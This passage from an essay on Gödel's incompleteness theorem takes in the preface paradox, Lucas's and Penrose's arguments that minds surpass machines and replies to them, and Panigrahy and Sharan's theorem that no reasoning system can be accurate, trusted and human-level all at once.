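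Suppose the book makes 1,000 claims, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that every claim is true is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. So the author has good reason to believe each claim, and also reason to think that at least one is probably false. With 5,000 claims, the chance that all are true falls below one per cent, and the remark in the preface is about as well supported as anything in the book.

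If she believes the 5,000 claims and the preface, her beliefs can't all be true. But if no claim in the book is the negation of another, she doesn't believe any sentence along with its negation. So the counterpart of Con(A) is true of her, even though her beliefs are jointly inconsistent. She also shouldn't believe everything that follows from her beliefs. If she believes whatever has at least a 99 per cent chance of being true, she can join ten of the claims with "and" and believe the result, but if she joins eleven, the chance that the result is true drops just below 99 per cent.

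One could object that high probability isn't enough for belief, so the author should believe only that each claim is very likely. Her full beliefs could then still be closed under deduction, but she would have very few about anything that took a long proof to establish.

The assumption of independence matters more. If the 1,000 claims were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true would still be 99.9 per cent. PA's theorems are closer to this case than to the author's book, because they all depend on the same axioms. Doubt about PA therefore doesn't grow as the program prints more theorems, provided that the machine runs correctly. So the preface paradox gives people a good reason not to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but it gives hardly any such reason to a program that lists PA's theorems. The program has a different reason to leave things out,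 because some consequences of its claims about itself would become false if it printed them.

In the truth-telling game, the author would lose whether or not she printed her preface. People who say what they reasonably believe are playing a different game, in which they can accept an occasional error in order to say more.

### Do minds outrun machines?

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The basic argument, as Schwarz gives it, starts with all the mathematical sentences I accept and everything that follows from them. If my mind is equivalent to a computer program, a program can list these sentences, so Gödel's theorem supplies a true sentence that isn't among them. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so it is among them after all. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a version of this argument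 in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Gödel himself was more cautious. As Charlesworth recounts, he concluded in his 1951 lecture only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. Even this conclusion depends on human mathematical reasoning being consistent. If it is inconsistent, a formal system that captured it would prove everything, so Gödel's theorem would not supply a truth the system couldn't prove. Alan Turing drew the opposite conclusion in 1947, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

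McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, argues that Penrose must assume both that human mathematical reasoning is sound and that we know beyond doubt that it is. Without the second assumption, a person who learned that some system F describes their reasoning could not conclude that F's Gödel sentence is true. The argument therefore shows only that if our reasoning is computable, either it is unsound or we can't know both which system describes it and that it is sound. Penrose thought it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of one's own firmest beliefs. McCullough replies that this is a point about psychology and carries little weight with people who accept that they might be wrong.

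McCullough illustrates the limitation with an experiment. A subject answers questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and the experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" A truthful subject can't press "no", even though that makes "no" the right answer, but can still know the answer privately. Now suppose probes read the subject's beliefs directly and flash a light marked "yes" or "no", and the experimenter asks whether the "no" light will flash. The subject can't even believe the right answer. If the subject concludes that the "no" light won't flash because their beliefs are always true, it flashes. Thinking harder doesn't help, and the result doesn't depend on whether the subject's brain is a computer.

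Giving up computability would not help Penrose much. McCullough points out that Gödel's argument applies to any suitable theory that can define what its own theorems are, including some whose theorems no program can list. One example is the theory whose axioms are those of set theory plus all the truths of arithmetic. If Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical description of the mind, not just the computational ones.

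Schwarz questions Lucas's inference from following a proof to knowing its conclusion. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "I don't know G". Whatever I know is true, so if I knew G, I would not know it. Therefore I don't know G, which proves G. I seem to know everything this proof uses, yet I can't come to know G by following it. The puzzle arises for any mind that can follow the proof, mechanical or not, so "I can see that the Gödel sentence is true" is not a safe premise.

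Whittle quotes a more moderate claim by Haim Gaifman, that a computer which can know only what it can prove cannot know that it never produces a contradiction. Gaifman adds that mathematicians who reflect on their own reasoning may find a system that formalizes it and infer that the system is consistent, but that this reflection can never cover all of their reasoning. Whittle objects that Gödel's theorem supports these claims only for consistency sentences coded in arithmetic, and that a theory might prove its consistency in other terms. Even within arithmetic, the checking agent is a counterexample to the claim about computers, though a somewhat trivial one, since it proves that it never prints a contradictory pair. Gaifman's claim about mathematicians holds up better. McCullough describes someone who keeps formalizing their reasoning and adding the Gödel sentence of the result. If they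 ever formalize all of it, including the step of trusting each formalization, the resulting system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

People also differ from the agents considered so far in that they retract assertions. Charlesworth remarks that we wouldn't normally call a colleague inconsistent for having asserted, decades ago, that 91 is prime and then that it is not. We would assume that the colleague had corrected a mistake, and nobody would use the contradiction to derive that 4 is prime. The colleague's total output still contains a contradictory pair, so the counterpart of Con(A) is false. Most people could reasonably claim that they will give up one of two contradictory beliefs when they notice the contradiction, which is closer to what Jeroslow's trial-and-error systems do.

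### Trusting a system from outside

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply the same ideas to AI systems, but they don't claim that people surpass all machines. Their system answers questions and may reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
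- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system has all three. One of the tasks they consider is deciding whether a program halts on every input. Given a system A, they construct a program that takes another program P and a record T, which is supposed to show A at work on P. It does the following:

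1. If T is not a genuine record of A examining P, stop.
2. If T doesn't end with the verdict that P always halts, stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return something different from its output.

If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts. But an accurate A can't give this verdict about the program itself. If it did, someone could feed the program its own text and the record of that verdict. To return an output different from its own output on that input, the program would keep calling itself and never halt, so A's verdict would be false. People who trust A can therefore conclude that the program always halts, but A cannot.

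People "provably" solve the problem only in the sense that they derive the answer from the assumption that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow that assumption to come from a proof, testing or anything else, but if it is false, the derivation establishes nothing. Giving A the same assumption wouldn't help it, because announcing the conclusion would make the conclusion false. This program has the same role here that the sentence D had for truthful agents.

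The definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding, since a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If a new system is trained to handle the program that the old one fails on, there is another program that the new one fails on. They also show that the difficulty remains when some error is allowed. If a system always finishes, and its stated probabilities of halting are within 0.25 of the true ones whenever it doesn't abstain, then there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

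The construction does not require A to be a machine or its examiners to be human. If a program described all of someone's verdicts, that person could not correctly certify the corresponding troublesome program, but a computer that assumed the person was accurate could certify it in a few lines.
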